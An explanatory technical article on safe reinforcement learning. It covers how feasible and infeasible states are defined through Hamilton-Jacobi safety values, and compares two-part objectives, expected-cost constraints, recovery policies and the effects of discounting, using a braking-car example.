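# Separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states in safe reinforcement learning

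## Safe states, feasible states and the two kinds of constraint

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn a task by trial and error and must not break certain safety rules. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door without running into anyone. Most methods train the program to maximize reward under a safety constraint. One design instead gives it two objectives and chooses between them based on the current state. In states where the program can still keep the safety rule forever, it maximizes reward while keeping the rule. In states where a breach is unavoidable, it ignores reward and tries to keep the breach small or return to safety. This design requires a precise definition of which states belong to each group.

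### Basic terms

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from whatever is ahead. An action, a, is what the program does next, such as braking at a certain rate. A policy, π, is the rule that assigns actions to states, and training changes this rule. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. An episode is one run from start to finish.

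After each action the environment returns a number, the reward r. The reward value of a state is the expected sum of all rewards from that state onward, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V_r^π(s) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward value, averaged over the starting states. (The letters are the usual ones; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, uses the same.)

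An online learner acts in its environment or a simulator while it learns, whereas an offline learner has only a fixed dataset, produced by an earlier policy called the behavior policy. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that offline learning appeals to people who care about safety because nothing can crash during training, so only the finished policy has to be safe. But an offline learner cannot try an action to find out what the action does.

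### A car and a wall

The violation function h(s) is positive when the state s breaks the safety constraint and zero or negative when the constraint holds. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the simple example of a car driving straight at a fixed obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance d from the obstacle and its speed v, and h = −d. When the car is 12 meters from the obstacle, h is −12, and it becomes positive once the car is past the obstacle.

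Real applications need a richer h. For emergency maneuvers on slippery roads, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, built one from two parts, the overlap between the car's outline and the obstacle's and a measure of how near the car is to losing stability. A smooth approximation to the larger of the two serves as h. (The sign is a matter of convention, and a trap. Some of the control literature, *CrossSafe* (2026) for instance, marks failure by h < 0, and then every maximum below becomes a minimum.)

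Satisfying h ≤ 0 is not enough to make a state safe, because a later violation may already be unavoidable. A car moving at speed v with maximum braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Yang and colleagues set b at 10 meters per second squared, so the stopping distance is v²/20, which is 20 meters at a speed of 20 meters per second (72 kilometers an hour). If the wall is 30 meters away, the car can stop with 10 meters to spare. If the wall is only 15 meters away, the car hits it after one second of full braking, still moving at 10 meters per second. At the start of that second h was −15, so the car had not yet violated the constraint.

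What matters is therefore the worst value of h still to come. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this the safety value. Under a given policy π it is

V_h^π(s) = max over all t ≥ 0 of h(s_t), starting from s_0 = s

and under the safest policy it is

V_h*(s) = min over π of V_h^π(s).

If the largest h on the trajectory is zero or below, so is every other h on it. For the car, V_h* is −d + v²/20, the stopping distance minus the available distance. The table compares V_h* with the safety value of a policy that never brakes at more than half force.

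| Speed | Distance to wall | h now | V_h* (full braking) | V_h^π (half braking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 30 m | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| 20 m/s | 15 m | −15 | +5 | +25 |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | −15 | −10 | −5 |

The second and third rows have the same h but opposite prospects. In the first row, the half-braking policy crashes from 30 meters, but a better policy would not, so the crash is due to the policy, not the state.

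A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy satisfies the constraint forever, which are those with V_h^π(s) ≤ 0. The largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy does so, which are those with V_h*(s) ≤ 0, and it therefore includes every policy's feasible set. When no policy is specified, a state is called feasible if it belongs to the largest feasible set and infeasible otherwise. The state in the first row of the table is therefore feasible, even though it is outside the half-braking policy's feasible set.

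During training, a policy's feasible set can be much smaller than the largest feasible set. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy on the braking task, its feasible set was small after 10 iterations and close to the largest one after 10,000. A learner that classified states as infeasible based on its own early crashes would wrongly include many from which a competent driver could avoid crashing.

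Checking the constraint a few steps ahead doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues also ran a planner that looked five steps (half a second) ahead, and it didn't brake hard until a collision was already certain. Planners with short horizons crashed from some feasible starting states. A ten-step horizon nearly eliminated the problem, but the horizon needed depends on the speeds and brakes, and a heavier vehicle would need a longer one, whereas using V_h doesn't require choosing a horizon.

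These definitions suit deterministic systems, which Yu and colleagues assume. If the dynamics or the policy is random, almost every state has some small probability of leading to a violation, as Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. A value that records only the worst case is then no longer useful. One remedy is to learn the probability of ever violating the constraint. Another, which Jiang and colleagues use for their cars, is to bound the disturbances and require safety under the worst of them.

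### Where the safety value comes from

Control engineers were computing feasible sets well before reinforcement learning researchers were. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, finds all the states from which a system may end in failure despite the best possible control. The remaining states form the feasible set. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, list the method's advantages: it handles nonlinear dynamics, treats bounded disturbances formally, and has good numerical tools.

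Its weakness is the amount of computation it needs. The standard solvers lay a grid over the state space and compute a value at each point, and a grid with M points along each of n dimensions has Mⁿ points. At 100 points per dimension, the braking car needs 10,000 points and a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used the grid approach in practice on systems of at most six dimensions, too few for most robots.

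Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn the safety value from sampled experience instead of computing it on a grid. Standard reinforcement learning methods estimate sums over time, but the safety value is a maximum over time. It has its own recursion, the safety Bellman equation, to which Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor so that repeated updates converge. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions. According to Ganai and colleagues, Yu's group had published results by 2022 on a 112-dimensional state made up largely of laser range readings.

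A neural network trained on samples can misplace the border of the feasible set with no outward sign of the error. Grid methods are approximate too, but their error comes from the spacing of the grid, and a finer grid reduces it. Ganai and colleagues list verifying that learned approximations preserve the safety guarantees as an open challenge.

### Limiting the average instead

Much of safe reinforcement learning makes no use of V_h. It charges for violations and limits the average bill. Each state has a cost c(s), which Yu and colleagues set at 1 when h is positive and 0 otherwise, while Zheng and colleagues use the size of the violation, max(h(s), 0). The cost value V_c^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of these costs from s onward. The problem is then to

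maximize E[V_r^π(s)] subject to E[V_c^π(s)] ≤ l

where the expectation runs over starting states and l is the cost limit, or budget, a number that the user picks. This is an expected-cost constraint. A hard constraint, by contrast, requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step of the trajectory, which is the same as V_h^π(s) ≤ 0.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a safety constraint and rank this one among the most popular. The reason is convenience. Cost value has the same form as reward value, so the same algorithms estimate both, and with a common discount factor a weighted sum of the two is again an ordinary value. That leads directly to the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with a weight λ, the multiplier:

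min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[V_r^π(s)] − λ ( E[V_c^π(s)] − l )

The multiplier λ sets how much weight cost gets relative to reward. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. The second raises λ if the average cost exceeds l and lowers it if the average cost is below l, while keeping λ at or above zero. The whole problem has a single λ, so cost gets the same weight on an empty road as it does ten meters from a wall.

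The multiplier λ also responds late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, while the policy stays fixed, the part of the objective that involves λ is linear in λ, with a slope equal to the limit minus the mean cost. Its minimum is therefore at λ = 0 when the mean cost is under the limit, and at the highest allowed value when the mean cost is over it. In practice λ moves in small steps, but once it has settled at zero, it still stays there until the mean cost has exceeded the limit.

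The more basic problem is that a policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still crash often. Suppose a policy for the braking car, whose brakes sometimes respond late, produces two trajectories equally often, both starting 30 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second. In the first, the car stops 10 meters short of the wall, for a cost of 0. In the second, it brakes too late and hits the wall, which ends the episode with a cost of 1 for the single violating step. Without discounting, the average cost is 0.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0.5 even though it crashes in half of its episodes. A limit of 1 would allow it to crash in every episode. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because with γ = 0.99 a crash at the hundredth step adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost.

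*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the expected-cost definition and states that it does not guarantee a cost within the limit on every trajectory. The constraint can still limit the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the expected number of violating steps. If each such step costs 1, without discounting, a limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1%. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability never exceeds 1. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) uses a limit of 25 per episode. It follows one trained policy per task through 40 episodes and examines the four with the highest costs. In the navigation tasks, violations accumulate over long stretches of those four episodes. In the locomotion tasks, costs stay near zero throughout, so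 a high-cost tail is not inevitable.

In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained four established expected-cost methods on the braking car and tested each trained policy from the same 15 starting states. Three of the four violated the stopping condition from at least one start. The fourth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), stayed feasible from all of them, but its task cost was on average 39% above the optimum. Hao and colleagues' own method also stayed feasible from every start and came within about 1% of the optimum. The comparison is small, and they had an interest in their method doing well. Because CPO also uses an expected-cost constraint and stayed feasible, the form of the constraint cannot fully explain the other three failures.

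In theory, setting the cost limit to zero turns the expected-cost constraint into a hard one, because costs are never negative and an expected total of zero leaves no room for violations. Zheng and colleagues explain that this works badly in practice because a learned cost value is an estimate and is hardly ever exactly zero, so almost no policy appears to qualify. The safety value can be negative or positive, so an estimate of −10 that is off by 2 still has the right sign.

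### When safety is already lost

If one starting state in twenty is infeasible, a policy can still meet a loose limit on average cost, because low costs from the other nineteen bring the average down. The hard constraint V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, however, fails at the infeasible state for every policy π, so a problem that imposes it on all starting states has no solution.

Such states can arise in ordinary driving, as when a pedestrian steps into the road or a patch of ice doubles the stopping distance. They also arise in training. Yu and colleagues note that it is common to draw starting states at random from all states where h ≤ 0, and some of these will inevitably be like the car at 15 meters.

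The policy must still act in infeasible states, where following the reward alone can make a violation worse. In the task of Yang and colleagues, the reward is −a², a penalty on braking effort. If the car is 15 meters from the wall and moving at 20 meters per second, a policy that maximizes only this reward will not brake and will hit the wall at that speed, whereas full braking would slow the car to 10. Once a violation is certain, a policy could instead minimize V_h, which makes the worst moment as mild as possible. It could also keep the total time in violation short, delay the violation, or head for the nearest feasible state even if the violation gets worse on the way. For the car, these aims mostly lead to the same action, braking. They can call for different actions when a robot has already entered a hazardous area and can still walk out.

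## Writing the two-part objective

For infeasible states, Yu and colleagues choose to minimize V_h. They combine this aim with reward maximization in a single optimization problem:

maximize over π: E[ V_r^π(s) · 1(s is feasible) − V_h^π(s) · 1(s is infeasible) ]

subject to: V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 at every feasible starting state s

The expectation is over starting states. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so exactly one of the two terms is active for any given start. From a feasible start, the objective is the reward value V_r^π, and the policy must satisfy the constraint. From an infeasible start, the constraint does not apply and the objective is −V_h^π, the negative of the worst violation on the trajectory, so maximizing it minimizes the worst violation. Whether a start is feasible depends on the environment, not on the policy being trained.

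V_h appears in both the constraint, where only its sign matters, and the objective, where its size matters. The constraint treats a car that stops ten meters short of a wall the same as one that stops one meter short. If the problem minimized V_h everywhere, the policy would always take the safest action and never get much done. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is needed only at the border of the feasible set.

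### A wall on a number line

A whole-number version of the braking car illustrates the formula. The state is (d, v), the distance to the wall and the speed. At each step the action is −1 (brake), 0 (coast) or +1 (accelerate). The new speed is v' = max(0, v + action), so the car cannot reverse, and the new distance is d' = d − v'. The violation function is h = −d, so touching the wall at d = 0 is still acceptable. The reward is v', which favors speed. The car can pass through the wall, so the calculation can continue after a crash, with −d measuring how far past the wall the car is.

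A car at speed v that brakes at every step travels another (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 meters, so at speed 3 it needs 3 meters to stop. Its safety value is therefore V_h*(d, v) = v(v−1)/2 − d. To compare actions, we need Q_h*(s, a), the worst value of h if the first action is a and the safest policy is followed afterwards. V_h* is the smallest Q_h* over the available actions.

| State (d, v) | h now | Q_h*, brake first | Q_h*, coast first | Q_h*, accelerate first |
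|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | −6 | −3 | 0 | +4 |
| (3, 3) | −3 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| (2, 3) | −2 | +1 | +4 | +8 |

At (6, 3) the car may brake or coast but not accelerate, and it chooses whichever of the two gives the higher return. With γ = 0.99, coasting once and then braking to a stop at the wall gives a return of 3 + 2γ + γ², or about 5.96, while the best safe plan that begins by braking gives about 5.93. So the car coasts, even though braking has the lower Q_h*.

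Coasting takes it to (3, 3), on the border of the feasible set. Only braking has a Q_h* of zero or less there, so the objective requires braking regardless of reward.

The state (2, 3) is infeasible, although the car is still two meters short of the wall. The car ends up 1 meter past the wall if it brakes throughout, 4 meters past if it coasts for one step first, and 8 meters past if it accelerates for one step first. Accelerating would earn the most reward, but the formula does not use reward in this state and selects braking.

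### What the split adds

Without the split, a single infeasible starting state makes the whole problem unsolvable. If training starts half the time at (6, 3) and half the time at (2, 3), no policy satisfies the constraint, because V_h^π is at least 1 at (2, 3), even though the car has a safe plan from (6, 3). At (2, 3), braking and accelerating both violate the hard constraint, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

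One repair is to impose the constraint only at states where some policy can meet it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this with a limit on expected cost at each state, noting that no appropriate policy exists for infeasible starts. This repair restores a solution but does not specify what the policy should do at (2, 3). If reward still counted there, the best policy would accelerate and never brake. Yu and colleagues' second term adds the missing preference, which is a sensible choice but does not follow from the hard constraint.

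The hard-constrained problem and the two-part problem are not equivalent in general, although Zheng and colleagues state as a lemma that they are. (Their lemma uses the cost value V_c instead of V_h, but the argument is the same for both.) With (2, 3) among the states, the hard-constrained problem has no solution, but the two-part problem does. The two are equivalent only when every state is feasible, in which case the second term vanishes and the problems are identical. Zheng and colleagues are more accurate in their main text, where they call the hard-constrained problem unsolvable at infeasible states and present the split as a modification. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) correctly claim equivalence only for feasible starting states.

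Zheng and colleagues offer no proof of their own and cite a proposition by Yu and colleagues, but it relates the two-part problem to a penalized problem, not to the hard-constrained one. Yu and colleagues use the penalized problem because a learner does not know in advance which starts are feasible, and this problem treats all starts alike. It maximizes V_r^π(s) − λ(s)·V_h^π(s), with a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, up to some maximum λ_max. At an infeasible start V_h^π is positive under every policy, so the multiplier rises to λ_max. By their proposition, the solution of the penalized problem approaches that of the two-part problem as λ_max goes to infinity, provided each has a unique solution.

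The wall example shows why the penalty works. Without discounting, total reward equals the distance traveled. A car that starts at (2, 3) and eventually stops past the wall travels 2 + V_h^π meters, so its penalized score is 2 + (1 − λ)·V_h^π. The car does best by braking if λ is above 1 and by speeding up if λ is below 1. A modest multiplier is enough here, but the threshold depends on how reward compares with violation, which differs from task to task.

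One step of the proof looks doubtful because it treats the policy's choices inside and outside the feasible set as independent, although a trajectory that starts outside may later enter. The step can be defended for deterministic systems, as long as the policy satisfies the constraint throughout the feasible set. A trajectory that starts inside then never leaves, so the policy's choices outside don't affect it. If a trajectory starts outside and later enters, h has already been positive and stays at or below zero after entry, so the choices inside cannot change the maximum of h.

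The defense assumes that the policy can choose its action in each state separately. A neural network can't quite do this, because its weights affect all states at once, and an update meant for infeasible states can spoil behavior in feasible ones. The average in the formula then trades units of reward against units of violation, and the share of infeasible starting states affects the result. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids adding the two quantities in its ideal problem by defining a separate problem for each starting state. But a single network that serves as the only policy still has to solve all of these problems.

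### Which starting states the formula needs

Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states include every feasible state, then any policy that satisfies the constraint has the largest feasible set. The largest feasible set contains the feasible set of every policy. If a policy satisfies the constraint at every feasible state, then its own feasible set contains all of those states, so the two sets are equal. The proof doesn't depend on reward, so the result holds for every policy that satisfies the constraint, not just the best one.

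The condition on starting states matters because the constraint covers only the states that runs start in or pass through. Suppose every training run of the toy car begins at (6, 3). The best policy visits (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) and stops at the wall. It never visits (4, 2), from which a car can stop with 3 meters to spare. A policy that takes the same path but would accelerate at (4, 2) and go through the wall still satisfies the constraint as written. If someone later puts the car at (4, 2), it crashes from a feasible state.

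Drawing initial states from all states with h ≤ 0, as is common, meets the condition even when the feasible set is unknown. But it also includes infeasible states like (2, 3), so the objective needs the second term.

In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurate the learned values are. Yu and colleagues checked it on a double integrator, in which the policy controls the acceleration of a point mass on a line. The feasible set of their trained policy closely matched a numerical solution. However, a numerical solution was available for comparison because the system has only two state variables.

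### At the start or at every state

Yu and colleagues' formula sorts starting states into feasible and infeasible, while several later methods apply the same rule at every state the policy visits. In Li and colleagues' version, if V_h*(s) ≤ 0, the policy takes the action with the highest reward value among those with Q_h*(s, a) ≤ 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest Q_h*(s, a). Li and colleagues describe this as a target for a single policy update, not an exact breakdown of the problem over whole trajectories. Zheng and colleagues and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) average the objective over all states in a dataset, which in effect treats every recorded state as a starting state.

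Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also split the objective by state, but they divide states by the current policy's feasible set, which grows during training. Each update raises the reward value inside that set and lowers a measure of future violation outside it. They contrast this with methods such as CPO, which only reduce violations when no update satisfies the constraint, until one does. Splitting by state lets the policy keep improving its reward where it is already safe. Yang and colleagues also argue that the choice of violation measure does not change the final feasible set or the policy inside it, so the choice matters only for behavior outside the set.

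The two kinds of split differ once a trajectory has recovered. Recovery always involves an actual violation, because a state that could reach the feasible set without one would itself be feasible. The toy car can't show this because it has no reverse gear. Suppose a robot starts inside a hazardous patch, where h = 3, and can walk out onto safe ground. A shallower patch, where h reaches 2, lies between the robot and the door, but there is a longer way around it.

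If the split is by starting state, the whole run counts as infeasible and reward does not count. The worst violation is 3 whether the robot then walks around the second patch, walks straight through it or stands still on the safe ground forever, so all three score −3. If the split applies at every state, the robot is in a feasible state as soon as it leaves the first patch. From then on it has to keep h at zero or below, so it must take the longer way around the second patch. Reward also counts again, so it should head for the door.

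A split by starting state also causes a problem for policies without memory. A robot that began on the safe ground is not allowed to cross the shallow patch, while a robot that came out of the deep patch can cross it without penalty. When both stand on the same spot, a policy that depends only on the current state must give them the same action. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, explain that this can happen whenever a problem combines several best or worst values over time, because the best action may depend on what has already happened. For their own problems, they add the best reward so far and the worst penalty so far to the state. A split at every state doesn't need these records, because the objective that applies depends only on the current state.

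If the starting states include every feasible state, a policy without memory behaves the same on safe ground under either split. States outside the patch are then feasible starting states, so the constraint and the reward apply there either way. The same condition also guarantees the largest feasible set.

Neither split requires the robot to leave the first patch. At a spot where h = 3, the worst value from now on is at least 3 whatever the robot does, so walking out and standing still both have Q_h* = 3. Li and colleagues also caution that their rule for infeasible states does not guarantee recovery. In a toy navigation task by Zheng and colleagues, agents that started in infeasible states first left them and then took safe paths to the goal, but an objective based only on the worst violation does not ensure this. Objectives that add up violations over time do favor leaving.

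### One policy or two

Yu and colleagues train one policy for both objectives. An older approach uses a separate policy for each and switches between them. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses a task policy that only maximizes reward and a recovery policy that only minimizes risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. A learned function Q_risk(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and then continues under the two policies. If the estimate is above a threshold ε_risk, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

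The switch depends on the proposed action as well as the state. If the estimates are accurate and the policies are competent, the agent would be allowed to coast at (6, 3), but proposing to accelerate there would trigger the recovery policy. The estimate is based on the two current policies rather than the safest possible policy, so the recovery policy may take over in many feasible states early in training.

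The size of a violation doesn't affect the risk, because every violation counts as 1 and ends the episode. At (2, 3), coasting and accelerating have the same risk, although one takes the car 4 meters past the wall and the other 8. The recovery policy would still brake here, but only because braking delays the crash by one step and so slightly lowers the discounted risk.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy executed a different one. Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating at (6, 3) and the recovery policy brakes instead, so the car earns a reward of 2 and moves to (4, 2). The training data then records that "accelerate" at (6, 3) earned 2 and led to (4, 2). If it recorded braking as the action, the task policy would learn about braking and might go on proposing acceleration indefinitely. Coasting is executed as proposed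 and earns 3, so the task policy can learn to propose it. When the researchers left out this relabeling in a task where a robot arm must lift one block without toppling others, the system rarely succeeded.

They tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations over the whole of training, with 1 added to each. By this measure Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and about 3 times better on the physical robot, where each method had only three runs. The comparison may flatter it somewhat, because Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the risk threshold and risk discount for Recovery RL first and then gave the same values to the other methods. (They tuned the other methods' penalty weights separately.)

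The quality of the recovery policy mattered a lot. In the two block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did well, and one without such a model did much worse. In most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the switch had usually detected the danger. Results on the block-lifting task were robust across a range of thresholds, but even with two policies, the user still has to choose ε_risk, a limit on the discounted probability of a violation.

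A single policy can weigh reward and safety together and needs no rule for switching between policies, but its reward and safety updates change the same network and can conflict. Zhang and colleagues maintain that this conflict persists even when the formula separates feasible from infeasible states. This is plausible because, at a feasible state near the border, the reward may favor the actions that the constraint rules out.

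They tested this on a double integrator that had to stay within 1 unit of the origin while the reward drew it toward points 2 units away. Their own method, which passes a task policy's actions through a learned safety filter, had no violations from feasible starts. Yu and colleagues' method gave very different results across three training runs, but this is suggestive at best, because there were only three runs and the method was a competitor's. From the 350 infeasible starts, Zhang and colleagues' method and ordinary reinforcement learning with a heavy fixed penalty on violations tied for the smallest average worst violation, so splitting the objective was not necessary for good performance from infeasible states in this simple system.

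### What "reach-avoid" means

Papers on this subject often describe a task as "reach-avoid", a term with a loose and a strict meaning. In the loose sense, it covers any task in which a robot should get to a goal and avoid hazards. Zheng and colleagues use it this way for their toy navigation task. Their formula maximizes a reward but does not require the robot to reach the goal, so a robot that stays safe and never arrives still satisfies the constraint.

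In the strict sense, reaching a goal set is itself a requirement. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal with a function g(s) that is zero or negative inside the goal set, and give the reach-avoid value as

V_{g,h}^π(s) = min over T of max{ g(s_T), max over t ≤ T of h(s_t) }

For each possible arrival time T, the inner expression is the larger of g at time T and the largest h up to time T. It is zero or negative only if the robot is in the goal set at time T and has not violated the constraint on the way. The minimum over T picks the most favorable arrival time.

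The reach-avoid value doesn't depend on anything after T, which can change which states are acceptable. Suppose the toy car has to get within 1 meter of the wall, so g = d − 1. From (2, 3) it brakes once and touches the wall at d = 0, still moving at speed 2. It has reached the goal without a violation, so the reach-avoid value is 0 and the task counts as solved. One step later, the car is 1 meter past the wall. The definition used by Yu and colleagues covers the whole future, so under it (2, 3) is infeasible.

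Sharpless and colleagues close this gap with a "reach-always-avoid" problem, which requires the agent to keep avoiding the hazard after it reaches the goal. In one example, a simulated F-16 must fly into a target airspace and not crash afterwards. Under this requirement, the toy car fails from (2, 3) but succeeds from (3, 3), where it can brake to 1 meter, roll up to the wall and stop. They also study a "reach-reach" problem, in which the agent must visit two goals in either order.

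Once arrival is a requirement, two categories are no longer enough. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, sort trajectories into four:

| | Reaches the goal | Never reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **No violation** | feasible and reachable | safe but unreachable |
| **Violation** | reachable but infeasible | neither |

States divide along similar lines, but a state can be feasible and reachable taken separately without being "feasible reachable" in the sense of Qin and colleagues. For example, if the only way to the goal leads through a hazard, one policy can stay safe forever and another can reach the goal, but no policy can do both.

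Qin and colleagues apply a two-part objective to this new division. Their measure is positive if the policy reaches the goal before any violation, and larger the sooner it arrives. It is negative if a violation comes first, and zero if neither ever happens. Where the measure is positive, the update maximizes reward while keeping the next state in the same region. Everywhere else, it increases the measure. A policy that leaves a robot parked safely in a corner would satisfy Yu and colleagues' constraint, so further updates there would try to increase its reward. Under Qin and colleagues' rule, the same policy first has to learn to reach the goal. They chose this rule for efficiency, because many feasible states don't help the policy reach the goal and exploring them wastes samples.

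So and colleagues make both arrival and safety hard requirements, then minimize a cumulative cost such as fuel, which is separate from the violation costs used in V_c. They argue that a weighted sum of goal reward and fuel can produce a policy that uses more fuel than necessary. A fixed fuel limit can be too low for any solution to exist, or so high that it doesn't make the policy save fuel. Their method adds the remaining fuel budget to the state and searches for the smallest starting budget that lets the robot arrive safely. In simulated robot tasks, it reached the goal about as often as existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost.

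Requiring the agent to reach the goal also worsens the problem of bad starting states, because a state can now fail because it is too far from the goal as well as because it is unsafe. Qin and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the agent can reach the goal safely from every starting state, since otherwise their problem would have no solution.

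## Learning the safety value that divides the states

The two-part objective needs the sign of V_h* at every state, and for most systems no one knows a formula for V_h*. For the toy car, it is v(v−1)/2 − d, but no such formula is known for a robot that steers by laser range readings. The learner therefore has to estimate V_h* from transitions, each of which records a state s, an action, the violation h(s) and the next state s'.

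### A recursion for the worst value

Under a fixed policy, the largest h on a trajectory is either the h of the present state or the largest h from the next state onward. Therefore

V_h^π(s) = max{ h(s), V_h^π(s') }

where s' is the state to which π leads. Yu and colleagues train with this version because they need the safety value of a policy that also pursues reward. The safest policy cannot change the present h either. It can only pick the action whose next state has the lowest safety value:

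V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V_h*(s') }

This is the safety Bellman equation that Fisac and colleagues used. Without the minimum, the right-hand side gives the value of a single action, Q_h*(s, a) = max{ h(s), V_h*(s') }.

The toy car at (3, 3) illustrates the equation. It can brake to (1, 2), where V_h* is 0, coast to (0, 3), where V_h* is 3, or accelerate to (−1, 4), where V_h* is 7. The smallest of these values is 0, which is larger than the current h of −3, so V_h*(3, 3) = 0.

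### Why training adds a discount

Such an equation has more than one solution, so starting with guesses and repeatedly replacing each with the right-hand side may not find the correct one. Suppose the car is parked 5 meters from the wall and the policy leaves it there. Then s' is the same state as s, and the equation becomes V = max{−5, V}, which holds for every V ≥ −5. If the network's first guess is +7, every update returns +7.

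This error can affect every state. If h never exceeds some number M, the constant V = M satisfies the safety Bellman equation at every state and classifies every state as infeasible. Guesses that start too low recover, because an update raises any value below h(s) to h(s) and later updates carry the correction back to earlier states. But a neural network fitted to random samples will overestimate the value at some states.

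In technical terms, the undiscounted update is not a contraction, as both Jiang and colleagues and Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out. A contraction brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. The usual repair, which also comes from Fisac and colleagues, is to train toward

(1−γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), min over actions of V_h(s') }

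The proof that this update is a contraction takes two lines. Let V and W be two sets of estimates, and let D be the largest gap between them at any state. The (1−γ)·h(s) terms cancel, so after one update the gap at s is

γ·| max{h(s), min V(s')} − max{h(s), min W(s')} |

≤ γ·(largest gap | V(s') − W(s') | over the actions) ≤ γ·D

The first inequality holds because taking a minimum over the same actions, or a maximum with the same number, cannot widen a gap. After n updates the gap is at most γⁿ·D, so there is only one solution, and the estimates approach it from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, this bound halves about every 69 updates. The parked car's estimate of +7 now drops to 6.88 after one update and keeps falling toward −5.

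Rao and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1−γ it ends and the score is the present h, so a distant violation counts for less because the episode may end before it happens. Discounting gives the update a single solution, but that solution is no longer V_h* and only approaches it as γ approaches 1, as Zheng and colleagues note when they define their own version.

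### Where discounting moves the border

The size of the error is easy to work out when h takes only two values, −1 in states that satisfy the constraint and M in states that violate it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses this h with M = 25. Take an infeasible state from which the best policy can put off the violation for k steps. In the violating state, the discounted value is M. One step earlier it is −(1−γ) + γM, which equals (M+1)γ − 1. Each further step back multiplies the first term by γ again, so k steps before the violation

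V = (M+1)·γᵏ − 1

The true V_h* is M at all of these states. The discounted value falls as the delay k grows and becomes negative once γᵏ is less than 1/(M+1), so the learner then mistakes infeasible states for feasible ones. The table gives the longest delay, in steps, at which the discounted value still has the correct sign.

| γ | M = 1 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 324 |
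| 0.999 | 692 | 3,256 |

The discounted target is a weighted average of h(s) and the undiscounted target, max{h(s), min V_h(s')}. Since h(s) is never the larger of the two, averaging can only lower the target. Discounting by itself can therefore make an infeasible state look feasible, but never the reverse.

Whether this matters depends on the task. The braking car of Yang and colleagues acts ten times a second and can stop from 20 meters per second in two seconds. If it will hit the wall despite full braking, it does so within 20 steps, so γ = 0.99 is good enough. But a delivery robot with too little charge to get back to its charger may drive normally for a thousand steps before it runs out of power on a crossing, and for most of that time a learner with γ = 0.99 and M = 25 would classify its state as feasible.

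Both remedies have drawbacks. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the reach about tenfold, but the gap between estimates then takes 693 updates to halve. Raising M extends the reach slowly, since at γ = 0.99 a tenfold increase in M+1 adds only 229 steps. The value also gets close to zero well before its sign flips. With M = 25 and γ = 0.99, the value 300 steps before a violation is about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 25, so a fitting error of roughly 1% of the scale is enough to flip the sign.

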